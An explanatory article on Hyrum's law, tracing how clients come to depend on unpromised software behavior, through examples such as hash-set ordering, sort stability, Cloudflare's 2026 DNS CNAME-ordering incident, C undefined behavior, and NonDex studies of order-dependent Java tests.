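# Hyrum's Law and the Downstream Consequences of Program Behavior

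## What Hyrum's law says and where it comes from

Hyrum's law is the observation in software engineering that "with a sufficient number of users of an API ..." The maintainers of a popular piece of software can therefore keep every promise they made about it and still break a stranger's program, because that program relied on behavior nobody promised. The law is named after Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google who spent years changing code that programs across the company relied on.

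### Interface, contract, implementation and client

Most programs rely on other programs. A weather app, for example, gets its forecast from another program, which gets its measurements from still others. An *interface* is the set of operations through which other programs use a piece of software. Programmers usually call it an API, short for application programming interface. The *implementation* is the code that does the work behind the interface. A car's steering wheel and pedals are its interface, and a driver can use them without thinking about the engine, which is part of the implementation. A *client* is a program or person that uses the interface.

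The *contract* is what the provider of an interface promises about its behavior. Often it is a page or two of documentation, but providers also make promises through published standards, agreed tests, and types, which fix what kind of data may go in and come out. The provider may change everything else, and even rewrite the implementation, and clients should not notice as long as the promises hold.

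But a client runs against the implementation, which always does more than the contract promises. An *observable behavior* is anything about a system that some user can detect, including the order of results, the time they take to arrive and the text of an error message. A client *depends* on a behavior if changing that behavior alone would make the client fail at its purpose. A client can depend on a behavior without its programmer knowing, and this happens often.

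### The order of five words

Google's book *Software Engineering at Google* (2020) gives an example of how this happens. A programmer puts five words into a set in the order apple, banana, carrot, durian, eggplant, and gets them back in the order durian, carrot, apple, eggplant, banana.

A set is a collection without duplicates, and programmers use one when a program needs to check quickly whether an item is already in the collection. Many sets do this by *hashing*. A hash function turns each item into a number, which determines the item's slot in a table. To look for "carrot", the program computes its number and goes straight to the matching slot, without reading the rest of the collection. To list the contents, the program reads the table from the first slot to the last, so the order of the list is a side effect of how the hash function numbers the items.

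In a simplified example, the slot is the remainder after dividing the hash number by the size of the table. The hash numbers here are arbitrary.

| Word | Hash number | Slot, table of 8 | Slot, table of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| durian | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| carrot | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| apple | 19 | 3 | 3 |
| eggplant | 13 | 5 | 13 |
| banana | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With eight slots, the words come out in the order in the book, but with sixteen slots and the same hash function, they come out as durian, apple, banana, carrot, eggplant. Either way, each word is in the set exactly once and the program finds it fast, which is all the provider of such a set normally promises.

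If the provider also promised the order, it would have to keep this hash function and this table size forever. Google's engineers give two reasons for wanting to change them. The first is that better hash functions and table layouts keep appearing, and adopting one changes the order. The second is *hash flooding*, an attack in which somebody who knows the hash function sends a server data that makes its table extremely slow, for instance by making everything land in the same slot. A less predictable hash function defends against this attack and also changes the order.

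Yet the order can look stable to anyone using the set. Unless the language shuffles it on purpose, as some now do, the order stays the same as long as nobody changes the hash function, the table size or the contents, so a programmer who runs the program a thousand times sees durian come first every time.

Suppose this programmer works on a grocer's web shop whose front page features whichever item comes first in the set. That item is currently durian, and the only photograph anyone has prepared is of a durian. Nobody decided to rely on the set's order. But if the provider switches to a hash function that puts banana first, the front page will be missing a photograph, so by the definition above the shop has depended on the order since the page went up.

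The programmer may not even know that a set is involved. Google's engineers point out that a library can pack the contents of a set into its reply to a remote procedure call, a request that one program sends to another over a network. The contents may look like an ordinary list to the recipient. Since lists have an order, the recipient has no particular reason to distrust the order of this one.

### Wright's observation and its name

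Wright worked for five years on Google's core C++ libraries, then on migrations of low-level infrastructure and tools for changing code across the whole company. He kept finding that the simplest change to a library broke something in a distant system. He described one such failure in a 2024 interview with the podcast Software Engineering Radio. While reorganizing some basic file-handling code, his team edited a comment, a note for human readers that doesn't affect what the program does. The edit shifted the line numbers in the file, and a test failed because somebody had copied an error message, including its line number, into the test word for word.

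Nobody would write a contract about the line numbers in error messages, and Wright agrees that the test was bad practice. The damage was also slight, since a failing test harms no customer. But changing the comment still broke a test that had been working.

Wright first called his observation the Law of Implicit Interfaces. An *implicit interface* consists of the behaviors that clients depend on even though the contract does not promise them. It grows with use, and Wright reasoned that with enough clients it would eventually match the implementation, so every change would violate some client's expectations. The provider then has to maintain what engineers call "bug-for-bug compatibility", which means reproducing the old version's mistakes in the new version because some client has adapted to them.

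Wright's colleague Titus Winters came up with the name "Hyrum's law" and did much to spread it. Google's book, which Winters and Wright edited with Tom Manshrek, gives the earlier name as "The Law of Implicit Dependencies". In the interview Wright traced both the familiar wording and the name to the book, but Willison (2018) posted the law on his blog, in the same words and under the same name, two years before the book came out. Wright told Software Engineering Radio that the idea "isn't a new observation" and mentioned an xkcd comic on the theme, in which a user complains that an update has stopped the computer from overheating.

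### Code that works now and code that lasts

The book introduces the law while distinguishing code that "happens to work" from code that "is maintainable". Google's engineers observe that the time a program needs to last varies by a factor of roughly 100,000, from minutes to decades, and that this determines whether it can rely on the order of a set. A script that will run once this afternoon can rely on the order, but doing so is a mistake in a program with no known end date, because given enough time somebody will have a good reason to change it.

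Google ran into this problem in 2006, when it upgraded its compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. The company had several thousand engineers by then and had not changed compilers in about five years, so most of its code had only ever been compiled with one version. The code worked with that version but had come to depend on its quirks throughout the codebase, and the mostly volunteer team that did the upgrade had to resort to shortcuts and workarounds.

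Google's engineers compare the law to entropy, a measure of disorder that never decreases in an isolated system. People still build efficient engines despite entropy, and maintainers can likewise plan for and reduce users' dependence on behavior that was never promised, though they can never eliminate it. The advice is sensible, but the analogy is loose because physicists can calculate entropy, whereas the book bases Hyrum's law on Google's experience and doesn't quantify it.

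### Parnas on assumptions

The idea that programs have connections nobody wrote down is about as old as software engineering. In 1971 the computer scientist David Parnas asked what connects the *modules* of a system, the parts into which its designers divide it. In a restatement a few years later, *Software Engineering or Methods for the Multi-Person Construction of Multi-Version Programs*, he wrote that "the connections between modules are the assumptions which the modules make about each other." He concluded that a programmer can safely change a module only in ways that violate none of those assumptions. He called it a dangerous oversimplification to point only to visible traffic, such as the calls one module makes to another and the data they share, as many people would have. The web shop and the set are connected by the assumption that durian comes first, which no diagram of the system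 would show. In *Modularization by Information Hiding*, a set of slides looking back on the 1971 paper, Parnas described "almost invisible connections" between modules that are supposed to be independent.

Parnas also thought the assumptions arise because good programmers use whatever information they have, according to Colyer's *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016), a blog summary of the 1971 paper. One of Parnas's examples was knowing the order in which a program sorts or searches a list. He thought it hopeless to tell programmers to ignore such knowledge, so the designer should keep it from them. Colyer wondered whether Parnas would now call it harmful to show a module's source code to other teams. Parnas replied in the comments that he would, and that those teams should get documentation of the interface instead.

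Parnas had some early evidence that modules can work together when their programmers rely only on the specifications. He reports that in the autumn of 1971, fifteen students working independently produced modules for an indexing program that passed a first round of testing and could be combined in 192 ways. Testers tried 25 of the combinations, and all of them ran. It was a small class exercise, and the students did not know in advance whose modules theirs would have to work with. They therefore had no chance to get used to a particular classmate's quirks, and that kind of familiarity is what matters most for Hyrum's law.

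Clients of real software do get that chance, even without the source code. Another comment under Colyer's summary comes from a developer of Hadoop, an open-source system for storing and processing data across many machines. In this developer's experience, the code of Hadoop's file system is too complex for outsiders to study in any depth, and the trouble comes from behavior that the developers never intended and that clients never consciously chose to rely on. For example, the file system lists files in sorted order, though nobody on the project decided that it should and the general standard for such systems leaves the order undefined.

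The developer's main example is HBase, a database that relied on writing to one file from several threads (parallel strands of a program) at once. The specification of the underlying Java operation did not require this to be safe. Hadoop's original code happened to make it safe, but a new encrypted version did not, and HBase broke. One proposal was to make the old safety optional to discourage people from relying on it. The developers rejected that, documented the behavior as part of the contract, and patched the encrypted version to match. Withholding the source code would not have prevented this, because the HBase programmers only had to run their program to see that it worked.

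### Spolsky on leaky abstractions

When Parnas tried his methods on operating systems, he found that hiding one feature of the hardware would make the system inefficient. "In plain English, not everything can be hidden!" he wrote. Three decades later, the programmer Joel Spolsky turned a similar complaint into a law in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), published on Joel on Software: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." An abstraction is a simplified picture of something complicated, like the one an interface offers its clients.

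Spolsky's main example is TCP, which computers use to send each other data reliably over the internet. TCP runs on top of IP, which may lose or scramble data. TCP hides this by checking what arrives and requesting replacements. But if the network is badly overloaded, everything slows down, and users who were never supposed to think about IP notice its effects. Databases leak in a similar way, since one query can take thousands of times longer than a logically equivalent query that returns the same results.

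Spolsky was mainly worried about the client's programmer, who has to learn what lies underneath to cope with the leaks. Hyrum's law concerns how the same leaks affect the provider. Once clients can distinguish the slow query from the fast one, some client will be built around the fast one, and the provider will get complaints if it later evens out their speeds.

### What the number of users adds

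Neither Parnas nor Spolsky made much turn on how many clients there are. In Hyrum's law the number of users is the condition on which everything else rests, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that each client has a probability *p* of depending on some particular unpromised behavior, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of *n* clients depends on it is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

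If *p* is one in a thousand, a provider with ten clients has about a 1% chance of breaking at least one of them by changing that behavior. The chance is 63% with a thousand clients and more than 99.99% with ten thousand. It rises because there are more clients, even if their programmers are equally careful. A provider with ten thousand clients also can't ask each one about a change, as a provider with ten could.

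Real clients are not independent. Wright told Software Engineering Radio that engineers at Google learn an unfamiliar API by looking at how others have used it, so one programmer's shortcut can end up in many programs. *p* also varies between behaviors. Google's engineers note that the difficulty of a change depends on how useful people find the behavior. If a behavior is of no use to anyone, *p* may be zero, and then no one will depend on it however many users there are. The word "all" in the law, which Wright reached by taking his observation to its extreme, is probably best read as a limit that very popular software approaches.

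### The question for an optimizer

An *optimizer* is a process or system that searches for the option that scores best on an objective. An AI coding agent acts as one when it keeps trying changes to a program until the tests pass or the program runs as fast as possible.

Suppose such an agent is asked to make the set faster, with the contract as its only constraint. It finds a better hash function and keeps every documented promise, but the change leaves a hole in the grocer's front page. The agent has done what its task required, and the task included nothing about a web shop. If Hyrum's law is right, a widely used interface will nearly always have some client like this. Can the contract then still serve as the boundary of an optimizer's task, or will the work have effects outside any boundary a contract can set?

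## What a contract leaves open and what users can observe

The provider could return the set of five words in different orders without breaking its promise. Most contracts leave similar gaps. Before asking whether a contract can set the limits of an optimizer's task, it helps to define when a change stays within the contract and when a client can notice it.

### Contracts as sets of permitted behaviors

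One can treat a contract as the set *P* of all behaviors the provider is allowed to deliver. If *B* is the set of visible behaviors an implementation can show, the implementation *conforms* when *B* ⊆ *P*, meaning that everything it visibly does is allowed. Butler Lampson's *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2021) defines conformance this way, but calls the contract the "spec" and the implementation the "code".

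An implementation does not have to show every behavior in *P*. If a provider promises an answer in less than 200 milliseconds, an implementation that always takes 20 milliseconds conforms, and so does one that takes anywhere from 5 to 150. Another of Lampson's examples is the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. Language standards often leave that order open, although a compiled program always uses a definite order. A contract is *underdetermined* when it permits more than one behavior for the same input, as these do.

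Programmers can turn a contract into working code in stages, a process computer scientists call *refinement*. Each stage settles something that the previous one left open. If each stage allows only behavior that the previous one allowed, the final code conforms to the contract. By the end, the programmers have made many choices that the contract did not require.

Conforming to a contract doesn't guarantee much by itself. Lampson points out that code that does nothing satisfies any contract that contains only prohibitions. A useful contract also has to state what the program must do, and preferably by when.

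A client is *correct relative to the contract* if it works with every conforming implementation, including those nobody has written yet. If it works with today's implementation but would fail with another conforming one, it is correct only relative to today's. Running the client can't establish which is true, because each test uses only one implementation.

### Sorting three tickets

Suppose a help desk keeps a list of tickets in the order in which customers arrived. Each ticket has a number for its urgency, where 1 is the most urgent, and a letter for the customer:

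(2,a), (1,b), (2,c)

The help desk's program passes the list to a sorting function. The function's contract has two clauses: the result contains exactly the items that went in, and the numbers never decrease from one item to the next. Customer b has to come first. The contract is silent about a and c, who are tied, so it permits two results:

- (1,b), (2,a), (2,c)
- (1,b), (2,c), (2,a)

A *stable* sort keeps tied items in their original order. Insertion sort takes the items one by one and places each after any earlier items that are smaller or equal, so it is stable and returns the list with a before c.

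Selection sort, in one common version, finds the largest item, swaps it with the last item, and repeats this on the rest of the list. It finds (2,a) first and swaps it with (2,c), which gives (2,c), (1,b), (2,a). It then swaps (2,c), the larger of the two remaining items, with (1,b), which gives (1,b), (2,c), (2,a). This sort is unstable, but it also conforms to the contract.

If the help desk serves tied customers in order of arrival, its program works with insertion sort but fails with selection sort, which puts customer a behind a later arrival. The program is therefore correct only with some implementations. Its programmer could fix this without the provider's help by sorting on urgency and then on arrival time. No two tickets would then be tied, so the contract would permit only one result.

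The provider could also fix it by promising stability. This removes behaviors from *P*, which can only help clients, since a client that works with every implementation in a set also works with every one in a subset. But the provider loses some freedom, because selection sort no longer conforms. The loss can be large, since the original contract permits 10! = 3,628,800 orders for ten tied tickets, and a client running on a stable sort only ever gets one of them.

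### What an observer can tell apart

Whether the two sorts differ depends on what the client observes. A client that only counts the tickets at each level of urgency gets the same counts from both. Programming language theorists call two pieces of code *contextually equivalent* if replacing one with the other never changes the outcome of any program built around them.

The programs around the code are its observers, and the definition is more useful when it specifies which observers are meant. Two implementations are equivalent for a class of observers if no observer in the class can distinguish them. Adding observers to the class, or letting them observe more, can reveal differences between implementations that were previously equivalent. Implementations that were already distinguishable remain so, because the earlier observations are still available.

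The four sorting functions in this example are the insertion sort and selection sort above and two merge sorts, A and B. Merge sort is a fast, stable method that sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves. A and B differ only in the wording of the error message they give when an item has no number.

| What observers can detect | Which sorts they cannot tell apart |
|---|---|
| Numbers in the result | All four |
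| Numbers and letters in the result | Insertion, merge A and merge B |
| The result and the running time | Merge A and merge B |
| The result, the running time and the error text | None |

Users can tell insertion sort from merge sort by how long each takes, because their running times grow at different rates as the input gets larger. For a million items in random order, merge sort needs about 20 million comparisons and insertion sort about 250 billion. At a billion comparisons per second, merge sort takes a fiftieth of a second and insertion sort takes roughly four minutes. Users could also tell them apart by memory use, since merge sort usually needs a second area to work in and insertion sort does not.

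Observers that can read line numbers, like the test that Wright's team broke at Google, can distinguish two versions of a program that differ only in a comment. Hardly any change to the code produces a version that is equivalent for such observers.

However, a client that can detect a difference may not depend on it. Most programs that could time a sorting function never do. If a change leaves the program equivalent, meaning that no client can detect the change, it cannot break any of them, but a detectable change might. Conforming to the contract does not provide the same guarantee, since selection sort conforms and still puts customer a at the back of the line.

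### Leaky and de facto specifications

Lampson thinks a contract can cover more than the results a program returns. It can also describe delays, failures and resource use, which can all be visible to clients, but it usually doesn't. He calls a specification *leaky* if it fails to describe some behavior that clients can see. His main example is running time, since an application can suddenly become far slower when somebody changes the code it relies on. He also mentions that network file systems caused many problems because programs assumed that looking up a file's details was fast, when over a network it could be very slow or never finish.

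Hostile clients can also use leaks. Cryptographers have long studied *side channels*, through which attackers learn secrets from the time a computation takes, the power it draws or the noise it makes. Two implementations that compute the same function may therefore differ greatly in what they reveal to an attacker.

But Lampson doesn't think leaks are always bad, and like Spolsky he considers them unavoidable in general. Sometimes the provider exposes internal details on purpose so that clients can run faster. Trying to describe everything makes a contract long and complicated, which makes it hard for clients to understand and for anybody to get right. He does consider *de facto specs*, his term for what Wright called implicit interfaces, usually bad. If the provider can't change the clients, he writes, "you are now stuck."

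He illustrates this with a Windows 3 application that had perhaps 10 million users. One of its routines made a minor change to a piece of text, perhaps removing the punctuation. In one place, because of a bug, the application gave the routine a wrong memory address, which happened to point to an unused area. The routine edited the garbage data there and returned, and nobody noticed that the real text hadn't been processed.

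In Windows 95 the wrong address had a different value and memory was better protected, so the same call crashed the application. Online updates didn't exist yet, and the fix went into Windows itself, as a check for this one call by this one application. No operating system's contract would include a promise that writing to a wrong address is harmless, even though it had been harmless for this application for years.

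### The incident at 1.1.1.1

On 8 January 2026, a change meant to save memory in 1.1.1.1, a DNS resolver run by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, stopped users across the internet from reaching the sites they wanted. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as www.example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach each other. A device sends a name to a *resolver*, which finds the address and returns it.

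A domain name is often an alias for another. For example, the owner of www.example.com may have made it an alias for cdn.example.com, and only the second name has an address. The resolver then returns a *CNAME record*, which links the alias to the other name, and a separate *A record*, which holds the address.

Each record comes with a limit on how long a resolver may keep it. In an example from *What came first*, by Cloudflare engineer Neuteboom (2026), the alias (a CNAME record) can be kept for an hour and the address for five minutes. After five minutes, 1.1.1.1 can fetch only a new address and combine it with the alias it already has. The old code made a new list, copied the aliases into it and added the address after them. The new code avoided the copying by adding the aliases to the end of the list that already held the address. Both versions returned the same records, but the new one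 sometimes put the aliases last.

Many Linux programs look up names through a function called getaddrinfo in glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. It reads the records from top to bottom, once, while keeping track of the name it currently needs an address for. Neuteboom traces what happens with each order:

| Step | CNAME record first | CNAME record last |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Look for www.example.com | Look for www.example.com |
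| Read first record | Alias found, so look for cdn.example.com | Address of cdn.example.com, wrong name, skip it |
| Read second record | Address of cdn.example.com, keep it | Alias found, so look for cdn.example.com |
| End of list | One address | No address |

When the CNAME record comes last, the function discards the address before reading the record that shows the address is needed. The calling program gets an empty answer, as if the site had no address.

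Some Cisco network switches, which connect the devices in an office to each other, crashed and restarted when they received a reordered answer. iTnews reported in *Cloudflare DNS reply change crashed Cisco SME switches* that administrators saw them reboot every 10 to 30 minutes. The crashes apparently recurred because the switches kept looking up names such as www.cisco.com and those of the servers they get the time from. Turning off these lookups stopped the reboots. In a notice published the same day, Cisco (2026) said the switches crashed because they could not handle a certain format of DNS response, and listed three product groups.

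The switches may have had this weakness for years before a popular resolver changed its answers. Cisco gives the bug number CSCvk43809 for its SG350 and SG550 models. A customer called ohornig (2018) had posted about that bug on Cisco's forum almost eight years earlier, after a change of DNS server made a group of switches reboot periodically. The post doesn't establish that the order of records was to blame then.

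The Cisco switches depended on the order of the DNS records they received: they stopped working when the order changed and nothing else did. But no programmer decides that a switch should crash if records arrive in the wrong order, so it was reasonable for an operator on a DNS mailing list to question whether the problem was one of "expectations", the word Cloudflare had used in its first statement. Abley (2026), in *Cloudflare CNAME ordering issue?*, replied that a blog post with the details was on its way.

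Most DNS clients had no trouble. Neuteboom's example is systemd-resolved, another Linux program that looks up names. It reads all the records into a collection, then searches all of them for each name it needs. It can find the address of cdn.example.com anywhere in the list, so it is correct under a contract that does not specify the order.

The change entered Cloudflare's code on 2 December 2025 and reached the testing environment on 10 December, where the problem went unnoticed for four weeks. The worldwide release began at 23:48 UTC on 7 January and had reached 90% of servers by 17:40 the next day. Cloudflare declared an incident 39 minutes later, started to undo the release at 18:27 and finished at 19:55. Neuteboom writes that Cloudflare's engineers had originally put CNAME records first on purpose but had never written a test for that order, because they found the wording of the standard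 ambiguous.

### The word "preface"

The standard is RFC 1034, which Paul Mockapetris wrote in 1987. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes internet protocols, treats it as one of the documents that define DNS. RFC 1034 describes the answer a resolver returns to a query as "possibly preface [presumably 'prefaced'] by one or more CNAME RRs", where RR stands for resource record.

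Neuteboom reads this as a description rather than a requirement. Current standards mark requirements with capitalized words such as MUST and SHOULD, but the IETF only fixed the meaning of those words in 1997. Mockapetris wrote that the order of records within a set is "not significant", but a set contains only records with the same name, type and class, so the remark doesn't cover a CNAME record and an A record. Neuteboom finds no clear rule about the order of different sets. He also notes that Mockapetris has resolvers restart the query at the new name when they find a CNAME record, which would work with the records in any order, but the code in glibc doesn't do this.

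Others think the order was never in doubt. The word "possibly" can be read to mean that there may be no aliases, but that any aliases come first. A decade before the incident, Mark Andrews (2015) of the Internet Systems Consortium, which maintains the DNS server BIND, made a stronger argument on an IETF mailing list. RFC 1034 contains a step-by-step procedure for building an answer. If the name is an alias, the server has to copy the CNAME record into the answer, switch to the new name and return to the first step. It copies the address records only on a later pass. Andrews could not see how anyone could follow these steps and put the address before the alias. He considered any implementation that put the address first to be broken, although he agreed that clients should be more robust.

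Abley and Neuteboom (2026), in *Clarification of Requirements for the Ordering of RRSets in CNAME Responses*, point to a gap in this argument. "Copying" a record into the answer does not necessarily mean adding it at the end, and RFC 1034 does not define the answer as an ordered list. Strictly speaking, they are right, but most programmers would carry out the steps as Andrews reads them, as Cloudflare's engineers did at first. Andrews also had nothing to defend when he proposed his reading.

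On Neuteboom's reading, the new version of 1.1.1.1 conformed to the specification and the incident is a textbook case of Hyrum's law, whereas on Andrews's, Cloudflare broke the contract and the incident was an ordinary bug. Lampson warns that it is surprisingly hard to write a complete and correct specification in English. Specialists were still arguing about one sentence and one procedure in this one nearly forty years after it was written, so an engineer who wants to follow it first has to decide what it requires.

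DNS has other, similar gaps. When an answer contains several CNAME records, resolvers differ over which one to follow in their next query. *Cloudflare CNAME ordering issue?* (X L, 2026) quotes tests in which BIND, Unbound and two other resolvers followed the first record, while Knot Resolver and PowerDNS Recursor followed the last.

### Turning the order into a rule

In 2015, Joe Abley, then at the DNS company Dyn, proposed that the IETF make the order official. His proposal, *Ordering of RRSets in DNS Messages* (Abley, 2015), was an Internet-Draft, a working document that may or may not become a standard. Ray Bellis answered on the mailing list that if anything needed clarifying, it was that clients MUST NOT depend on the order. Paul Vixie (2015) replied that more than a billion simple clients and a few tens of millions of resolvers already depended on it, and would fail to read an answer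 whose CNAME record came after the records for the name it pointed to.

In an exchange that included Andrews, one programmer admitted to having written one of the parsers concerned. He wrote that the order of records "should not have mattered, but now does", and blamed naive implementers, including himself. Somebody also filed a bug report against *net*, a package in the Go programming language's standard library, because its DNS client relied on the order too.

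Making clients tolerant is also harder than it sounds. BIND once mishandled answers because of the order of two related records, one of them a DNAME, which redirects a whole branch of names. Evan Hunt recounts in *order of records in DNAME responses* that the developers rewrote the code to handle any order and introduced another bug. Hunt thought it would have been simpler to reject such answers as malformed, and he proposed a rule that would allow this.

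Abley's draft expired. On 14 January 2026, six days after the incident, Abley, who by then worked at Cloudflare, resubmitted it with Neuteboom as co-author. *Ordering of RRSets in DNS Message Sections* (Abley and Neuteboom, 2026) proposes that a server MUST treat the answer as an ordered list and add new sets of records at the end, and that a client MAY refuse an answer built any other way. The companion draft on CNAME responses, from the same day, covers only aliases and would have clients accept them in any order.

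When the IETF's DNS operations group met in March 2026, the two engineers had slides summarizing the reactions. Readers found the wording too broad, according to Abley and Neuteboom, because an "ordered list" could also forbid harmless mixing of different types of address for the same name. They wanted a rule about aliases only, and they wanted to move part of the burden to the clients. The proposals compare as follows:

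| Proposal | Servers | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| Main draft | MUST add new records at the end | MAY refuse any other order |
| Companion draft | MUST put aliases first, in the order of the chain | SHOULD accept any order |
| Mailing-list feedback | SHOULD put aliases first, in the order of the chain | MUST accept any order |

The main draft would make the glibc code correct under the contract without any edits, while the feedback wording would make the same code violate the standard. Servers could also still send old clients an answer they can't read, since SHOULD in an IETF standard allows exceptions for good reason. The companion draft looks safest for devices already in use, because it sets strict requirements for servers and calls for tolerance from clients, but doesn't allow servers to rely on that tolerance.

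The slides describe a revised version as straightforward. It appeared in August 2026 with the same rules as in January. In the list of changes, Abley and Neuteboom explain that they raised the version number "while we wait patiently for wg time", meaning time on the working group's agenda. This version lapses on 7 February 2027 unless they renew it again.

Meanwhile, Cloudflare has restored the old order and doesn't intend to change it, since some of the affected devices may never receive an update. So the order is fixed in practice, whatever happens to the draft. Whether providers should generally write such behavior into their contracts is a separate question, which involves how they keep other behavior free to change.

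### Undefined behavior in C

The contracts for sorting functions and DNS resolvers set some requirements for the provider, but in C and C++ the contract sometimes requires nothing. The 1999 C standard, which Ruohonen and Sierszecki quote in *Undefined Behavior in C and C++* (2026), defines *undefined behavior* as behavior that follows certain errors or nonportable constructs in a program and on which the standard "imposes no requirements". The provider here is the compiler, and its clients are the programs it translates.

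Integer overflow is a common example. On most machines, a C program stores an ordinary whole number in 32 bits, so the largest possible value is 2,147,483,647. When a sum exceeds this limit, most processors wrap around to the negative numbers. Suppose a programmer wants to add 100 to *x* and checks for overflow by testing whether *x* + 100 is less than *x*. If the sum has wrapped around, the test is true, and the program can stop before the error does any damage.

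But overflow of such numbers is undefined in C, so a compiler may assume that it never happens. Under that assumption, *x* + 100 is never less than *x*, so the test can never succeed, and the compiler may delete it to make the program faster. The C standard permits this, even though it removes the programmer's safety check.

Once a program does something undefined, *P* contains every possible behavior, so every compiler conforms whatever it does with the program. Almost no such program can be correct relative to the contract, because it would have to work even if the compiler made it crash or delete its own data. If it works, it is correct relative to a particular compiler with particular settings. The help desk could protect itself by sorting on arrival time as well, and a DNS client can search the whole answer, but here the client's only remedy is to avoid the undefined operation. The Windows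 3 application was in the same position, since writing to a wrong address is undefined in C too.

Compiler writers have a case for using this freedom, since they can't know what each programmer intended and the language standard is their only agreement with all of them. Programmers object that an optimization shouldn't delete a safety check. The benefit also seems modest. Ruohonen and Sierszecki cite research in which these optimizations brought only small gains in speed, and other work in which they led to security bugs.

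In May 2026, Ruohonen and Sierszecki measured how much undefined behavior an ordinary user triggers on a Linux desktop. They recompiled nearly all of its software with a tool that logs undefined behavior as it occurs, then carried out 59 simple tasks, such as adding 2 and 2 in the calculator, watching a YouTube video and listening to a minute of internet radio. They recorded almost 11,000 warnings from 32 programs and libraries, counting each line of source code once. Logging in alone produced more than 500. Most of the warnings came from a single graphics library, so the total reflects this desktop more than C programs in general. It also excludes seven packages, including a browser engine, that they could not build with the tool.

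A warning does not prove that a program depends on what the compiler did. Some undefined behavior is harmless in practice, and the tools that look for it also raise false alarms. To count real dependencies, someone would have to change the compiler's behavior at each flagged line and see which programs stop working.

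## How often users depend on behavior that was never promised

A client depends on a behavior if it would fail once that behavior changed, even if nobody ever changes it. Waiting for software to break therefore misses some dependencies. To count dependencies, someone has to change the provider's behavior in ways the contract allows and see which clients fail.

### Changing the library and rerunning the tests

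Shi, Gyori and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Assumptions on Deterministic Implementations of Non-deterministic Specifications*, ran this experiment on Java programs. Their tool, NonDex, replaces parts of the Java Standard Library with versions that behave differently but still match its documentation. It then runs each program's own tests to see which fail.

Ke and Marinov's *Evaluating NONDEX for Modern Java Ecosystem* describes how researchers first searched the library's documentation for words such as "order" and "not specified", and looked at methods (Java's name for operations) that return arrays. They found 31 methods whose contracts allow more than one result, and wrote a model of each that picks at random among the permitted results. The model of a set, for instance, returns the items in a random order. If the documentation gives only a minimum length for an array, the model can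 return a longer one.

A test might put the numbers 1 and 2 into a set, print the set and expect [1, 2]. It passes every time with the ordinary library. NonDex runs it once that way and then, by default, three more times with the randomized library. If the set prints as [2, 1] in any of those runs, the test fails and NonDex flags it. Tests that fail with the ordinary library don't count, since something else must be wrong with them.

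A single test may call the randomized methods thousands of times, so a failure doesn't show which behavior the test relied on. Gyori, Lambeth and colleagues, in *NonDex*, added a search for the calls that cause the failure. It restores the ordinary results for half of the calls and reruns the test. If the test still fails, the cause is among the calls that remain random; otherwise, it is among the restored ones. The search then splits that half again. The restored calls still use up random numbers, so the others shuffle exactly as before.

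Gyori and colleagues used binary search to look for the cause of failure in 75 tests, which made between 5 and 9,710 randomized calls each. Even 9,710 calls take only about 14 halvings. For 74 of the tests, the search narrowed the cause to a single call. These tests fit the definition of dependence almost exactly, because changing the result of that one call, and nothing else, makes them fail.

### What NonDex found

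Shi and colleagues tried NonDex on open-source projects and on students' answers to a programming assignment. In 2025, Ke and Marinov ran a newer version on projects that use Maven or Gradle, two common Java build tools.

| Sample | Size | With at least one dependent test | Dependent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects, 2016 | 195 | 21 (10.8%) | 60 |
| Student submissions, 2016 | 72 | 34 (47.2%) | 110 |
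| Maven projects, 2025 | 125 | 31 (24.8%) | 734 |
| Gradle projects, 2025 | 121 | 25 (20.7%) | 267 |

The Maven projects had 108,008 passing tests in total and the Gradle projects had 103,947, so well under 1% of the tests depended on behavior the library does not promise. But between a fifth and a quarter of the projects had at least one such test.

The 2025 counts exclude many tests that NonDex flagged, because a test can also fail for reasons unrelated to the randomized library, such as a slow server. Ke and Marinov reran the flagged tests 50 times with the ordinary library, dropped those that still failed, and examined the rest by hand. In Apache Pulsar, a messaging system, NonDex flagged 507 tests under one version of Java and 298 under another, but only 12 were confirmed. NonDex flagged tests in 36 Maven projects, and 31 of those projects remained after the check. The confirmed share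 of Maven projects with a dependent test is 24.8%. Ke and Marinov give the share as 28.8% at one point, but that figure counts all 36 flagged projects.

They also suggest that such tests have become more common since 2016, when the share was 10.8%. The comparison is loose, as they partly acknowledge. For 2025 they chose projects changed within the past year, with more than 1,500 GitHub stars for Maven and a threshold of 200 for Gradle. (GitHub is a site where programmers share code, and stars are users' bookmarks.) They dropped every project that did not compile on their machine, which left 125 of 207 Maven projects and 121 of 244 Gradle projects. The tool had also changed. It already covered 41 methods by the end of 2016, and it now runs on Java versions that did not exist then.

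Projects may also have grown. Large projects consist of several modules, and although only 3.1% of the Maven modules in the 2025 sample contained a dependent test, a project with more modules is more likely to contain one, even if programmers are as careful as before.

The number of tests is an even poorer guide to the number of assumptions. One project, jBPM, accounts for 361 of the 734 Maven tests. In other projects, a single assumption about one method caused roughly 50 tests to fail, and a one-line change fixed them all.

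Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-Specific Fixes for Flaky Tests with Wrong Assumptions on Underdetermined Specifications*, looked more closely at what such tests rely on. They ran NonDex on 200 projects and collected 275 failing tests whose cause the tool could locate. In 152 of them, the cause was the order of a hash-based set or map (a map stores values under keys). Another 93 came from getDeclaredFields, a method that lists the named pieces of data in a Java class. The list is documented as having no particular order, but the Java versions of the time returned the fields in the order the programmer had written them, which looks so sensible that few people would suspect it was accidental.

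### Failing tests and failing products

A test can fail even when the product works. For example, a program that stores 1 and 2 in a set may work with them in either order, while its test accepts only one. Zhang and colleagues found such a test in Graylog, a server for managing log files. The test required items in a certain order, and they replaced that check with one that accepts any order. Graylog's developers accepted the fix, which required no change to the product.

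Sometimes the product's own code makes the assumption. In Hadoop, a data-processing system, one routine passed on the fields from getDeclaredFields in whatever order it received them. Zhang and colleagues changed it to sort them by name first. But the failure NonDex had exposed was in a test that expected a particular measurement first, and it is unclear whether any Hadoop user would have noticed a different order.

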